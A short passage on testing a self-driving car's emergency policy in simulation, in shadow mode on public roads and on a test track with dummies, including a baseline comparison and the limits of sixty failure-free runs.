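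In closed-loop simulation, each action changes what happens next. The developer should start each run several seconds before the danger, so that the car has time to slow down, and count how many runs end in a forced choice. A car that rarely reaches a forced choice may be better than one that handles each of them well. Running a simple policy, such as braking in lane, on the same scenes would also help. If the trained policy causes as much injury as the simple one, its moral training has added nothing useful on those scenes.

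The developer could then run the policy in a car on public roads and record what it would have done while a human driver or the existing software drove. This would measure the policy's delay on the car's computer and its rate of false alarms in real traffic, but it would almost certainly produce too few emergencies to test the policy's moral choices.

On a test track, the policy could finally control the car, with soft dummies in place of people. Engineers could check, on wet and dry roads, whether the car recognises the scene, starts to act in time and follows the path it selected. Even after sixty runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 5 per cent. The engineers decide where to put the dummies and which path counts as correct, so a pass would mean the car can carry out a judgement people have already made.
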